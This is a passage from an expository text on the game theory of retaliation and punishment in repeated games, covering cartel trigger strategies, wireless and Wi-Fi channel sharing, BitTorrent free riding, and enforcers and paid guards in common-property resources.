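The group has to choose the trigger and the length of the punishment together. According to *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006), a lower trigger price makes punishment rarer but cheating more tempting, while a longer punishment makes cheating less tempting but wastes more.

Suppose the members of the ten-player public good see only the total contributed, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half a unit. If the total appears to fall short of ten by at least a certain amount, three retaliators withhold for a set number of rounds, and the greedy player withholds with them. The table gives the shortest punishment that deters the greedy player when *m* is 0.4 and δ is 0.9.

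| Apparent shortfall that triggers punishment | False alarms per round | Breaches detected | Rounds of punishment | Time spent punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 15.9% | 84% | 3 | 32% |
| 1.0 units | 2.3% | 50% | 3 | 6% |
| 1.5 units | 0.1% | 16% | 12 | 1.6% |

The most tolerant trigger misses five out of six breaches, but it deters them as well as the other triggers do and wastes the least time. A breach is over 100 times as likely as noise alone to produce an apparent shortfall of 1.5 units, but only about five times as likely to produce one of half a unit. Retaliators therefore do better to punish at length only when the evidence is strong than to punish mildly when it is weak.

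Three retaliators have too little power to wait for a shortfall of two units before they withhold. They would detect only 2.3 percent of breaches and could not deter the greedy player even by withholding forever. A larger group of retaliators can use a more tolerant trigger, provided they all act on the same signal.

Porter found that a cartel often does best to make its price war permanent, according to a 1992 survey by the economist David Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). Even with the best trigger price and price-war length, the firms should not restrict output as much as a monopoly would because, as Porter showed in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981), allowing somewhat higher output in normal times reduces the temptation to cheat, so the cartel needs less punishment. As demand becomes noisier, the best output rises or stays the same, so noise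 can weaken cooperation even between price wars. The same is true as the number of firms grows, and with very many firms, output reaches the level they would choose without a cartel.

Green and Porter considered only punishments in which firms play the one-round equilibrium for a fixed time. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, removed this restriction and found that a best symmetric equilibrium needs only two output levels and two ranges of prices. The firms produce the cooperative output as long as the price stays in one range. Otherwise they switch to the punishing output and keep to it as long as the price stays in the other range, so the length of the punishment depends on the prices they observe.

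The same three economists later extended the method to a general class of repeated games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990). They search for the set of payoffs that equilibria can provide, rather than searching through strategies. Each payoff combines what a player earns now with what it can expect afterwards, and the expected part must itself be the payoff of some equilibrium. Their "bang-bang" result lets them concentrate the search on extreme continuations. In the symmetric cartel, the firms respond to each price by moving to either the best equilibrium or the worst, with no intermediate punishment for a price that is only slightly suspicious.

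### A strategy that corrects mistakes

Players can also make mistakes in what they do. In *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, Murase and Baek (2018) looked for a strategy for the repeated public goods game that recovers from such mistakes without letting others exploit it. In their model, a player occasionally does the opposite of what it intended, and everyone sees what it did.

The strategy had to meet three requirements. If everyone uses it, the group must cooperate almost all the time as errors become rare. Nobody may earn more in the long run than a player who uses it, whatever the others do. It must also earn more than unconditional cooperators when playing against them, so that they cannot gradually replace it.

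A strategy with the first two properties already existed for two players, but it fails with three. If one player withholds by mistake, the other two withhold in response. Each then sees the other withholding and continues to protect itself by withholding. This is the same problem the two retaliators have in the channel, although here everyone sees all the moves.

Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to check all 1.1 trillion strategies for three players that depend on the last two rounds. About 3.5 million protected their user from exploitation, but none kept the group cooperating. The best cooperated only about an eighth of the time. Under these strategies, it takes two errors to break up cooperation and two to escape mutual defection, so the group drifts between the two.

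They then added a third round of memory to 256 of these strategies, which changes the prescribed move in 15 situations. It now takes three errors to break up cooperation, but two can still end mutual defection, so the share of time spent cooperating approaches 100 percent as errors become rarer.

Cooperation recovers quickly after a single mistake. Suppose Alice withholds by accident while Bob and Charlie contribute. In the next round, Alice contributes and the other two withhold, so she loses what she gained. In the round after that, all three contribute again.

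Players using the strategy need to remember more rounds than the number of errors it tolerates, or others could exploit their willingness to recover. Suppose Alice remembered only two rounds but returned to cooperation after any two errors of her own. Bob and Charlie could stop contributing together, profit while she still contributed, and wait until she withheld too. They could then make the same moves that honest players would make if Alice had just erred. Alice couldn't tell the difference from the two rounds she remembered, so she would return to cooperation, and they could exploit her again. If she remembered a third round, she could see that everyone was withholding before the supposed errors and refuse to cooperate.

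For *n* players, the memory must cover at least *n* rounds. A player has to keep defecting as long as even one other player always defects, so mutual defection survives up to *n* – 2 errors. Cooperation has to survive one more, *n* – 1, which requires at least *n* rounds of memory. Murase and Baek had not yet found a strategy for four players, though they expected that they could build one from the three-player version.

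This strategy is a poor model for a retaliator in a group of bystanders, because its third property leads a player to exploit unconditional cooperators. If a player using it withholds once by mistake and nobody reacts, that player keeps withholding every other round. The strategy also depends on everyone agreeing about what happened, so it doesn't solve the problem of two retaliators who each misread the other.

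### Forgiving some alarms

Retaliators can limit the damage more simply by ignoring some signs of defection at random. In Wolitzky's partnership game, each partner earns 2 if both work and nothing if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker earns 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose the project succeeds 95 percent of the time if both work and 55 percent if one shirks.

With δ at 0.9, partners who stop working forever after the first bad result earn an average of 1.38 per round. If they ignore 85 percent of bad results at random, the threat still deters shirking and they earn 1.875. With δ at 0.99, partners who stop after the first bad result earn only 0.34, because patient players lose more when a false alarm ends cooperation. Partners can ignore almost 99 percent of bad results and still earn 1.875. However, they need a shared random signal so that they forgive or punish together.

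Without shared information, players can even lose their motive to punish. In *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024), two partners cooperate and each then receives a separate signal about the other, with independent errors. A partner who expects the other to cooperate will attribute a bad signal to noise. That partner also learns nothing from the signal about what the other saw or will do next, and so has no reason to act on it. But if both partners ignore bad signals, neither has a reason to cooperate.

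Randomised retaliation can solve this too. Each player retaliates after a bad signal with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If cooperation is worth 1 per round, cheating gains 1 more and δ is 0.9, that probability is about one in nine when errors are rare. Each player is then willing to follow the plan whatever they believe the other saw. Wolitzky notes that this makes the equilibrium less realistic, since an indifferent player might act on a slight change of mood instead of last round's signal.

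### Waiting for more evidence

Retaliators can also collect evidence over several rounds before responding. *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (Phan, Park and van der Schaar, 2010) describes such a scheme for the slotted channel. During a review period, all devices follow the fair rule and count their own successful packets. A device with too few successes then transmits in every slot for a fixed period, after which all devices start a new review.

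In one example with five devices, the threat of punishment has to deter any device from transmitting with probability 0.7 in each slot instead of the fair 0.2. The review lasts 23 slots and the response 94. Judging from the reported figures, a device punishes if none of its packets got through during the review. A greedy device escapes punishment in only 7 percent of reviews, but when everyone complies, at least one device punishes after 53 percent of them.

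Despite these false alarms, total throughput falls by only 12 percent. In 38 percent of cases, a single device punishes and takes the channel, which doesn't change the total. In another 15 percent, two or more punish and nothing gets through. The total doesn't show how much the other compliant devices lose when one punishes alone.

Longer reviews make both kinds of error rarer and can make the loss as small as the designer wants. But Phan and colleagues give near and distant slots equal weight. If players discount the future, a long review gives a greedy player more time to profit before anyone responds. Wolitzky puts the longest useful review at roughly 1/(1 – δ) rounds, which is only ten when δ is 0.9.

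The timetable also keeps devices from treating one another's punishment as a new offence, because they ignore everything that happens during the 94 slots. Even devices that detected nothing have to wait until the period ends, because others may be punishing.

### Marking a retaliation

A retaliator could instead announce that it is punishing. Phan and colleagues mention this alternative to the fixed timetable but leave it out because their devices do not communicate.

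In Griffin and Kesidis's channel, an announcement would help even if the retaliators didn't coordinate further. Suppose each of the two retaliators with ρ = 0.001 knew the other's rate and allowed for it when estimating the greedy player's rate, but still chose its own rate as if it were punishing alone. By the formulas, each would settle at 0.36 instead of 0.89, and the greedy player would settle at 0.16. Each bystander would succeed in 1.8 percent of slots, about 34 times as often as in the deadlock. But a greedy device could make the same announcement, so the others would need a way to check it.

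Signals that identify the offender can prevent almost all the losses from false alarms. Levin attributes this result to Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, who showed in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can come close to full efficiency if the signals distinguish one player's breach from another's. The group can then shift future payoffs from the suspect to the others instead of reducing everyone's.

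Wolitzky's partners could do this with money if each had a separate public signal. With the same error rates as before, a partner with a bad signal would pay the other 2.5. Shirking gains 1 but raises the chance of paying by 40 percentage points, so it brings no net gain. False alarms still happen, but the payments only move money between the partners and cancel out on average.

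## What does retaliation cost, and does it help to aim it at the offender?

Retaliators who can only withhold contributions reduce what the group produces, and most of the loss falls on players other than the offender. The table gives payoffs for a single round of a ten-player public good game with a marginal return of 0.4, one greedy player, two retaliators and seven bystanders.

| Situation | Greedy player | Each retaliator | Each bystander | Group total |
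|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| The group tolerates greed | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 37 |
| The retaliators withhold too | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 31 |

Once the greedy player has withheld, a retaliator earns 0.2 units more when both retaliators punish than when nobody does. It gains 0.6 by keeping its own unit and loses 0.4 because the other retaliator also keeps one. The greedy player loses 0.8, and so does each bystander, because all ten players draw equally on the pool. Punishing the offender by 0.8 units therefore takes 5.6 from the seven bystanders combined, while the two retaliators together gain 0.4.

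With *k* retaliators, each retaliator's payoff changes by 1 – *mk*, so the upper limit is 1/*m* retaliators (2.5 here), the same as for renegotiation. A bystander loses *mk* for any number of retaliators.

### When a punishment pays for itself

Each withheld unit costs the group *mn* – 1, or 3 units in this example. If *k* retaliators withhold for *T* rounds, they cost the group *kT*(*mn* – 1). Suppose the offender then contributes in *R* rounds in which it would otherwise have withheld. The group recovers *R*(*mn* – 1), so it comes out ahead if

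$$R > kT$$

The marginal return and the size of the group cancel out, so retaliation benefits the group only if it produces more rounds of contributions than it withholds. If two retaliators each withhold for five rounds, they must get more than ten extra rounds of compliance from the one offender. If the punishment has only an even chance of working, it must produce more than 20 extra rounds when it does work. After a false alarm there is no extra compliance to gain, so the group recovers none of its loss.

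The same rule holds for each bystander, who loses *mk* in a round of punishment and gains *m* in a round of restored compliance. The retaliators break even sooner, when *R* exceeds *T*(*k* – 1/*m*). With three retaliators, each of them needs half a round of compliance per round of punishment to break even, while each bystander needs three rounds. With two retaliators, the retaliators need none. Retaliators who consider only their own payoffs may therefore continue a punishment long after the bystanders would want it to stop.

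Discounting makes the rule stricter because the costs come first. Even if the offender complies forever afterwards, the punishment is worthwhile for the group only if

$$\delta^T > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

When δ is 0.9, two retaliators can withhold for at most three rounds. Grim trigger, in which they never stop withholding, exceeds this limit, so it is useful only for deterring the first breach.

### A threat that works and a threat that fails

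A threat that deters costs nothing, because nobody withholds. The next table adds up each player's payoffs over 20 rounds, without discounting.

| What happens | Greedy player | Each retaliator | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat deters and nobody withholds | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| The group tolerates greed throughout | 92.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| One breach, five rounds of punishment, then compliance | 79.6 | 78.6 | 73.6 |
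| The greedy player never gives in | 76.8 | 75.8 | 56.8 |

In the third row, the punishment removes ten player-rounds of contributions and produces 14 rounds of compliance. That makes it worthwhile, but a bystander ends up only 1.6 better off than under tolerance. In the last row, the greedy player does worse than if it had complied, but the bystanders suffer far more.

Suppose a bystander could choose between tolerating greed and living with retaliators who never relent. Compared with tolerance, the bystander gains 8 units if the threat deters the greedy player and loses 15.2 if that player holds out for all 20 rounds, so it should accept the retaliators only if the threat has at least about a two-in-three chance of working. A retaliator does better than under tolerance whether or not the threat works. Bystanders and retaliators can therefore disagree about whether to make the threat even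 when they agree on how likely it is to succeed.

### Why total throughput misleads

Total throughput in the shared channel stays the same when one device turns greedy, as follows from the formulas of Griffin and Kesidis. When one device transmits at rate *g* and the other *N* – 1 keep to the fair rate of 1/*N*, the total is

$$g\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} + (N-1)\,\frac1N\,(1-g)\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-2} = \left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1}$$

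The rate *g* drops out because every packet the greedy device gains is one that the others lose. Successful retaliation lets the bystanders get packets through again, but the total is slightly lower than under a complete takeover. It is 37.6 percent of slots in the equilibrium with one retaliator, compared with 38.7 percent.

The geometric mean of the ten shares is a better measure because it is zero if any device gets nothing. It is 3.9 percent under the fair rule, about 2.9 percent with the retaliator, and zero under the takeover.

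Bystanders' losses from retaliation also differ from those in the public good. A device that transmits constantly leaves bystanders with no throughput, so retaliating against it takes nothing more from them at that moment. Retaliating against milder greed does reduce their throughput, because they still have some. In the public good, a bystander loses the same amount from retaliation however much the greedy player withholds.

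### What aiming would save

Suppose the ten-player group could impose the same loss of 0.8 on the offender directly, with a fine like those used in laboratory experiments. The offender would still end the round with 3.8, but everyone else would have 3.6, and each bystander would avoid a loss of 0.8. Before subtracting the cost of imposing the fine, the group total would be 36.2 instead of 31.

Excluding the offender can hurt the other members even less. If the members divide a yield of four units for each unit contributed, nine contributors who exclude the offender get 4.0 each, the same as under full cooperation. The offender keeps only its own unit, as it would if all nine withheld their contributions. One round of exclusion is enough to deter a greedy player if δ is at least 0.2.

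Both calculations assume that the group knows whom to punish and can do so. Designers of wireless networks and file-sharing systems have tried several ways to meet those conditions.

### Equalising throughput on Wi-Fi

A Wi-Fi station listens until the channel is free and then waits for a random number of short time slots before it sends. It draws that number from a range called the contention window, which it enlarges after a collision. A greedy station can keep its window small even after collisions. *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks* (Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues, 2005) studies what happens when several stations do this. A greedy station with a fixed window of *W* transmits in 2/(*W* + 1) of slots, so with a window of 1 it transmits in every slot.

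The one-round game among greedy stations has the same two families of equilibria as the slotted channel. Either one station sets its window to 1 and takes all the throughput, or at least two set their windows to 1 and nobody gets anything through. With two greedy stations and windows of up to 32, there are 63 equilibria, and in 62 of them one station takes everything. Čagalj and colleagues nevertheless consider the remaining outcome, collapse, the most likely, as Park and van der Schaar do for the slotted channel.

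The greedy stations would do much better if they all adopted the same moderate window. In simulated networks of 20 stations, the best common window was about 30 when ten stations were greedy and 20 when seven were. But each could then gain by shortening its own window, so they need a way to detect and punish any station that does.

Each greedy station measures every other station's throughput over an observation period. If another station's throughput exceeds its own by more than a set tolerance, it treats that station as an offender. But over short periods, Wi-Fi can give stations with equal windows unequal throughput. In a test with 30 stations that all had a window of 30, the station under observation got 6 percent more throughput than the one it was compared with, so a tolerance of 5 percent caused false alarms.

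A tolerance above 10 percent or an observation period of at least 15 seconds reduced the false alarms, but the detector then missed more stations whose windows were only slightly below 30. It easily caught stations with windows of 20 or less, since their throughput was far above the tolerance. A tolerant detector therefore mainly misses the breaches that do the least harm.

The punishers interfere only with the offender's packets, for long enough to bring its average throughput down to theirs. If the offender got three times as much as a punisher over 20 seconds, the penalty would last 40 seconds, and both would average the same over the full minute. Punishers can target the offender because only one Wi-Fi station can successfully use the channel at a time, so the others can tell whose packet they are hearing.

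Equalising deters the offender even though it leaves the offender no worse off than its punishers. The shorter the offender makes its window, the less throughput the punishers get, and the less the offender has left after the penalty. So it does best by matching their window.

Simulations with ten greedy and ten rule-keeping stations show how much throughput is lost to the penalty when the offender doesn't respond to it. Most of the greedy stations used a window of 30, while the offenders used shorter ones. Offenders that responded lengthened their windows step by step whenever they detected the penalty. The table gives average throughput in bytes per second.

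| Situation | Each offender | Each other greedy station | Each rule-keeping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offender persists | 7,650 | 7,826 | 1,286 |
| One offender gives in | 11,577 | 11,448 | 2,318 |
| Three offenders persist | 2,565–2,843 | 2,544 | 270 |
| Three offenders give in | 10,185–10,356 | 10,172 | 1,981 |

The penalty equalises throughput among the greedy stations in every case. But if one offender persists, the network's total throughput is a third lower than if it gives in, and if three persist, it is more than three-quarters lower. Aiming the penalty at offenders does not prevent these losses, probably because their spoiled packets still take up time on the channel.

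Even when the scheme works, each rule-keeping station gets only about a fifth as much as a greedy one, which gives it a reason to become greedy too. The punishers are themselves greedy stations, and they enforce a common level of greed instead of the original Wi-Fi rule. Čagalj and colleagues expect that all stations would eventually join them. They argue that the network would then be at least as efficient as ordinary Wi-Fi, so the scheme can prevent a collapse.

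The detector also depends on conditions that many networks don't meet. Every station must hear every other, always have packets of the same size to send, and carry an identifier that nobody else can forge. Stations with longer packets would get more data through without cheating, and the detector would wrongly flag them. Čagalj and colleagues suggest comparing waiting times in such networks instead.

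### Retaliating without a target

In *Selfishness, Not Always A Nightmare*, Chen and Leneutre (2007) studied a simpler response to greed on Wi-Fi. Each station observes the contention windows the others used in the last stage and copies the smallest. If one station halves its window, all the others halve theirs in the next stage, and the offender loses its advantage. Every station in this model retaliates, so there are no bystanders to protect.

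A station that shortens its window gains only until the others react, and afterwards all of them, including the offender, have more collisions. If the players care enough about the future, the best common window is therefore an equilibrium. So are many shorter windows, down to the point where sending packets is no longer worthwhile.

The two schemes differ in how a group can recover from windows that are too short. Under the copying rule, a station that lengthens its window alone gets less throughput, and it goes back to the smallest window in the next stage. To lengthen their windows together, the stations follow a leader that announces each new window while it searches for the best one. With a targeted penalty, one station can lead without announcements. It lengthens its own window, treats the stations that haven't done so as offenders, and punishes them until they follow. In a simulation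 by Čagalj and colleagues, seven greedy stations that started with windows of 5 lengthened them this way to 20, where their combined throughput peaked.

Copying the smallest window is also sensitive to error, since one station that underestimates another's window can lead all of them to shrink theirs. Chen and Leneutre offer a more generous version that averages observations over several stages and ignores small differences.

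Jerzy Konorski went further and did without station identities. In *A Game-Theoretic Study of CSMA/CA Under a Backoff Attack* (2006), he showed that stations can infer from successful transmissions how many others are behaving selfishly, but not which ones. Under his strategy, CRISP, each station switches between the standard setting and a selfish one in response to what it observes. He designed it to make fair and efficient sharing a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Offenders can't escape the response by changing their names, but it affects every station that shares the channel.

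### When neighbours won't join a boycott

Some networks can refuse service to a single member. In a wireless ad hoc network, devices use battery power to relay one another's packets, so a selfish device saves power by dropping other devices' packets while still sending its own. Its neighbours can punish it by refusing to relay its packets, but the computer scientist Dave Levin showed in *Punishment in Selfish Wireless Networks* (2006) why such a boycott can fail.

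Suppose device A can reach its destination only through B and then C. B wants to communicate only with C, so it doesn't need A to relay its packets. If B drops A's packets, A can refuse to relay for B, but B loses nothing. C could hurt B by joining the boycott, but it would lose its own exchange with B, so A is left to punish B alone.

Isolation is generally not a reliable punishment if the free rider has even one neighbour that gains from dealing with it. The others could threaten to punish that neighbour too, but they would have to detect the dealings, which the two could hide with encryption.

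Levin proposes that the injured device block the channel around the free rider instead. A single device can do this without its neighbours' help, and he proves that the threat can sustain cooperation among players who care about their long-run average payoffs. But blocking the channel halts the connections of every device within two hops of the punisher, and it burdens the punisher more than relaying packets would. A group that cannot organise a targeted boycott is therefore left with untargeted retaliation.

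Blocking can also spread. A device farther away may notice that its neighbour has stopped relaying packets but not know that another device is blocking the channel. It then treats the neighbour as a free rider and blocks the channel too, which makes other devices look like free riders. Levin warns that this could continue indefinitely and suggests that devices might need to punish only with a limited probability.

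The severity of the punishment also affects devices that already cooperate. Wireless noise sometimes prevents a device's neighbour from hearing it relay a packet. Devices can drop some packets and let others blame the noise if punishment is mild, but may relay the same packet several times to make sure they are heard if it is harsh. If one relay in five goes unheard, sending every packet twice is worthwhile once the benefit of being seen to cooperate is more than 6.25 times the cost of relaying a packet once. The extra copies use power and capacity without delivering any more data.

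### BitTorrent's private refusals

BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, makes it much easier to refuse one user. It divides a file into pieces, and the people downloading the file send one another the pieces they have. Each transfer uses a separate connection, so a user can stop sending to one person without affecting anyone else's connection.

*Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes how the program chooses whom to upload to. It normally uploads to four other users and refuses the rest, which Cohen calls choking. Every ten seconds it reviews the choice and favours those who have recently sent it data fastest. One connection is a trial, given to a user regardless of what they have sent, and it moves to another user every 30 seconds. Without trials, newcomers would have nothing to trade and nobody would discover better partners.

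Users lose almost nothing by retaliating this way. When a user stops uploading to a free rider, the capacity goes to somebody else, often a partner who gives more in return. The break-even rule for withholding doesn't apply, because the refusal redirects a contribution instead of destroying it. The punisher also doesn't have to give up anything now to gain compliance later.

But the system turned out to be less robust than Cohen claimed in his title. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues (2008), in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, explain the weakness by showing that the program runs something closer to an auction than to tit for tat. The highest bidders win equal shares of a user's upload capacity, so a bidder that gives far more than it needs to win gets no more than one that only just wins.

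Suppose a user divides 100 kilobytes per second evenly among four connections, and four other users send it 40, 30, 20 and 10. The top three senders get 25 each, and the fourth connection is the trial. The user sending 40 could cut its contribution to 11 and still get 25.

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, built a program called BitTyrant to exploit this. It gradually sends less to each partner that keeps reciprocating, and sends more again if the partner stops. It uses the saved capacity for more partners, choosing those that send back the most relative to what it sends them. In their model, a user sending 100 kilobytes per second on each connection could cut this to 15 and reduce the chance of reciprocation by only about one percentage point.

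Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and a standard BitTorrent program side by side in 114 groups of real users, with the same upload limit. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads took half the time or less. Its advantage came mostly from users with fast connections, who had been giving more than they needed to. Piatek and colleagues conclude that most of BitTorrent's performance comes from this generosity rather than from the threat of refusal.

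If every user becomes strategic, the effect depends on what they do with the capacity they save. In tests on a network of 350 computers, downloads became faster when every user ran BitTyrant but still contributed all their capacity. When users with fast connections withheld the capacity that brought them no benefit, the average download time for a user with a slow connection rose from 314 to 733 seconds. BitTyrant users avoided the standard retaliation because they always gave just enough to keep reciprocation going.

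*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) presented another strategic program, BitThief, and showed that it could download entire files without contributing any real data. Levin and colleagues explain that it collected as many trial connections as possible. Each user might refuse it after the trial, but there were always others. Abolishing the trials would punish such free riders more heavily, but in earlier experiments that Levin and colleagues cite, doing so also lengthened the average download.

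Some programs were less likely to offer a trial to users who had taken more than they gave, but a free rider could escape its record by reconnecting under a new identifier. Piatek and colleagues note that programs could prevent this by remembering network addresses. Refusing to send data has no effect on users who already have the whole file, and Cohen observed that they often stopped uploading as soon as their download finished.

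Levin and colleagues propose dividing each user's upload capacity among the others in proportion to what they send that user. In the example, the user sending 40 would get 40 back, but only 15.5 if it cut its contribution to 11. They prove that users in their model then have no reason to give the minimum or to split themselves into several identities. The Wi-Fi penalty has a similar advantage over a fixed threshold, because it grows with the offence and leaves less to gain by stopping just short of a limit.

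### What targeting requires

To aim a punishment, a group must recognise its members over time, attribute a breach to the right one, and cut that member off from something it values. When identities are weak, a BitTorrent user can abandon a bad record by taking a new identity. The problem is worse if one person can hold several identities at once, since each can receive its own trial or share.

A group needs larger fines when it is less sure who withheld. In the ten-player public good with δ at 0.9, a fine imposed in the next round must be at least 0.67 to cancel the gain from withholding. The minimum rises to 1.33 if the group identifies the offender only half the time, and to 6.7 if it knows that someone withheld but has to pick one of the ten at random. A fine of 6.7 is more than anyone earns in a round, and each innocent member would expect to lose as much as the offender.

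Keeping people out of a commons is difficult by definition, so exclusion is the hardest condition for a commons to meet. The groups most likely to need retaliators are therefore often the least able to aim retaliation at the offender.

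## Why would anyone take on the retaliator's job?

A fine hurts only the offender, but imposing it usually costs the retaliator something. Suppose two members of the ten-player public good fine the greedy player a total of 0.8, at a cost of 0.2 each. In a round when the greedy player withholds, the two end with 3.4 each and the seven bystanders with 3.6 each. If the fine makes the greedy player comply, all nine benefit equally, so each of the two would do better to leave the job to someone else.

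A player who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. As Henrich and Boyd point out, people who punish defectors provide a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. Explaining cooperation by the threat of punishment therefore raises the question of why anyone punishes.

Retaliators who withhold, by contrast, earn more in the round by retaliating. If there are two, each earns one unit more than a bystander, who would gain 0.6 by joining them. The group doesn't have to persuade anyone to retaliate, but it may struggle to stop the rest from joining in. A bystander who copied the highest earners would copy the greedy player as much as the retaliators, since all three withhold and earn the same. Because retaliators also withhold, anyone who missed the original breach may mistake one for a cheat and punish it.

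Most research on who punishes concerns fines and similar targeted penalties, where the punisher pays.

### Enforcers in a changing population

Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, asked whether people who punish at their own expense can survive in a population that gradually copies whatever pays best. Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, restate the model in a compact form. Each of *n* users of a fishery or forest is a cooperator, a defector or an enforcer. Cooperators and enforcers put in a restrained effort, *x*_c, and defectors a higher one, *x*_d. A unit of effort costs *w* and brings an average return *A*, which falls as total effort rises. Every enforcer fines every defector an amount δ, at a cost of γ to itself. (In this model δ is the fine, not the discount factor.) If *s*_c, *s*_d and *s*_e are the three types' shares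 of the population, their payoffs are

$$\pi_c = x_c(A-w)$$

$$\pi_d = x_d(A-w) - n\delta s_e$$

$$\pi_e = \pi_c - n\gamma s_d$$

Breen and Tavoni call their enforcers vigilantes, but unlike the vigilantes of Griffin and Kesidis, these enforcers never overuse the resource. An enforcer never earns more than a cooperator, and earns less whenever there are defectors to fine. Selfish players who knew when the game would end would therefore never enforce.

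The users in this model don't plan ahead. Each type's share changes according to the replicator equation,

$$\dot s_j = s_j(\pi_j - \bar\pi)$$

where π̄ is the average payoff. A type that earns more than average spreads, and one that earns less shrinks. A population without defectors can resist a small number of them if the enforcers' share is large enough:

$$s_e > \frac{(x_d-x_c)(A-w)}{n\delta}$$

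The table in Breen and Tavoni's paper gives the condition with this sign, but their text reverses the two efforts, which would make any fine sufficient. Multiplying both sides by *n*δ shows that the enforcers' combined fines must exceed the gain from overuse. The threshold for retaliators who withhold has the same structure, apart from the delay before they respond.

Sethi and Somanathan give an example with ten users, a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1 to impose it. If restraint means the effort that is best for the group, and overuse means the effort in the one-round Nash equilibrium, then restraint earns 1.24 and overuse earns 1.56 more before fines. The critical share of enforcers is 0.195, so two in ten are just enough.

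Enforcers can survive an outbreak of overuse because they lose much less than defectors do. Suppose one user in ten is a defector, four are enforcers and five are cooperators. By the formulas, the defector earns 1.83 less than a cooperator, while each enforcer earns only 0.10 less. Defectors therefore disappear quickly, and enforcers spend less on imposing fines as the number of defectors falls. By the time overuse has died out, the ratio of enforcers to cooperators has fallen by only about 6 percent.

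Universal overuse is also stable, no matter how large the fine. A rare enforcer would lose payoff by punishing nearly everyone, while its fines would barely lower the defectors' average payoff. In the example, each user gets 0.32 when everyone overuses the commons.

The cost of imposing a fine affects how large an outbreak of defection the enforcers can overcome, but not the critical share, because nobody pays that cost when there are no defectors. In a population of only enforcers and defectors, with a cost of 0.1 per fine, the enforcers in the example win from any starting share above about 15 percent. If the cost were 0.4, they would need about 38 percent.

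### What happens when the cheating stops

Once the defectors are gone, enforcers and cooperators earn the same, so nothing keeps the enforcers' share from drifting down. Each new outbreak of defection also leaves the enforcers slightly worse off. Sethi and Somanathan acknowledge that if defectors keep reappearing and no new enforcers arrive, the enforcers' share eventually becomes too small to stop them. The retaliators in the public good have the same weakness, because they too earn the same as bystanders while their threat works.

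New enforcers can prevent this. Sethi and Somanathan calculated what happens if newcomers, a third of them enforcers, continually replace between 0.5 and 5 percent of the population. The population can then stay at about 56 percent cooperators and 44 percent enforcers, with fewer than 1 percent defectors. This mix is stable only because some newcomers are willing to enforce for reasons other than payoff, such as upbringing. The model explains how such people can survive, but it doesn't explain why they are willing to enforce.

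A temporary shock can also end cooperation permanently. If a rise in the resource's price increased the gain from overuse by half, the critical share in the example would rise from 0.195 to 0.29. A community whose enforcers had drifted down to a quarter of the population would then begin overusing the resource and continue after the price fell again.

Sethi and Somanathan illustrate such a breakdown with the forests of Kumaun in northern India, where villages had long regulated their own woodland. The colonial government took over vast areas between 1911 and 1917. After protests and fires, it opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of the region in 1925. People could now legally cut wood in another village's forest, so local sanctions no longer deterred them. Over the next five years they cleared the forests faster than ever before.

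Enforcement can also end in partial compliance. Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2015) modelled communities that stigmatise people who take too much and found a wide range of conditions in which norm-keepers and violators coexist.

### Paying guards

Many communities pay guards instead of relying on volunteers. Breen and Tavoni cite examples from the Italian Alps, medieval Japan and the Swiss village of Törbel. In their version of the model, guards don't harvest. They live on equal shares of a tax, which is a fraction α of what the users earn from the resource.

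The tax gives people a reason to take the job even when nobody cheats. Guards share the revenue, so the job attracts people when there are few guards and loses some to harvesting when there are many. Without defectors, the guards' share of the population settles at the tax rate, α, where a guard earns as much as a user does after tax. A 20 percent tax therefore supports two guards in a group of ten, and they don't gradually quit as unpaid enforcers do.

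Breen and Tavoni emphasise that the tax also takes a fraction of what a defector gains by overusing, so the critical share of guards is 1 – α times that of unpaid enforcers. This advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because they assume that users work harder to make up for the guards, who don't harvest. If cooperators and defectors raise their effort by the same proportion, the gain from overuse after tax is the same as it was without guards, and so is the critical share.

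Guards can also persist when everyone overuses the commons, because they collect tax whether or not their fines deter overuse. If the fine in the ten-user example were 0.2 instead of 0.8 and the tax were 25 percent, then by the formulas the population could settle at about 15 percent guards and 85 percent defectors. Each defector would pay 0.30 in fines but gain 0.35 from overuse, so it would have no reason to stop. Unpaid enforcers could not persist here, since they would earn less than cooperators.

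The model also assumes that everyone pays the tax, although each user would prefer that the others paid for the guards. In Kumaun, some villages paid their watchmen from a voluntary fund. Sethi and Somanathan suggest that villagers could sustain such a fund by sanctioning people who didn't contribute, as long as it was easy to see who had paid. Collecting the money therefore raises the second-order problem again, but it may be easier to solve here because a missing payment is easier to detect than a felled tree.

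Even perfect enforcement cannot preserve a resource if the rule allows too much use. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a central inspector who fines users for taking more than the rule allows from a resource that regrows. In one example, the rule lets users take half the stock per unit of time, while the stock can grow by at most 30 percent. The resource runs out even though the fines bring everyone into compliance.

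### Punishing those who fail to punish

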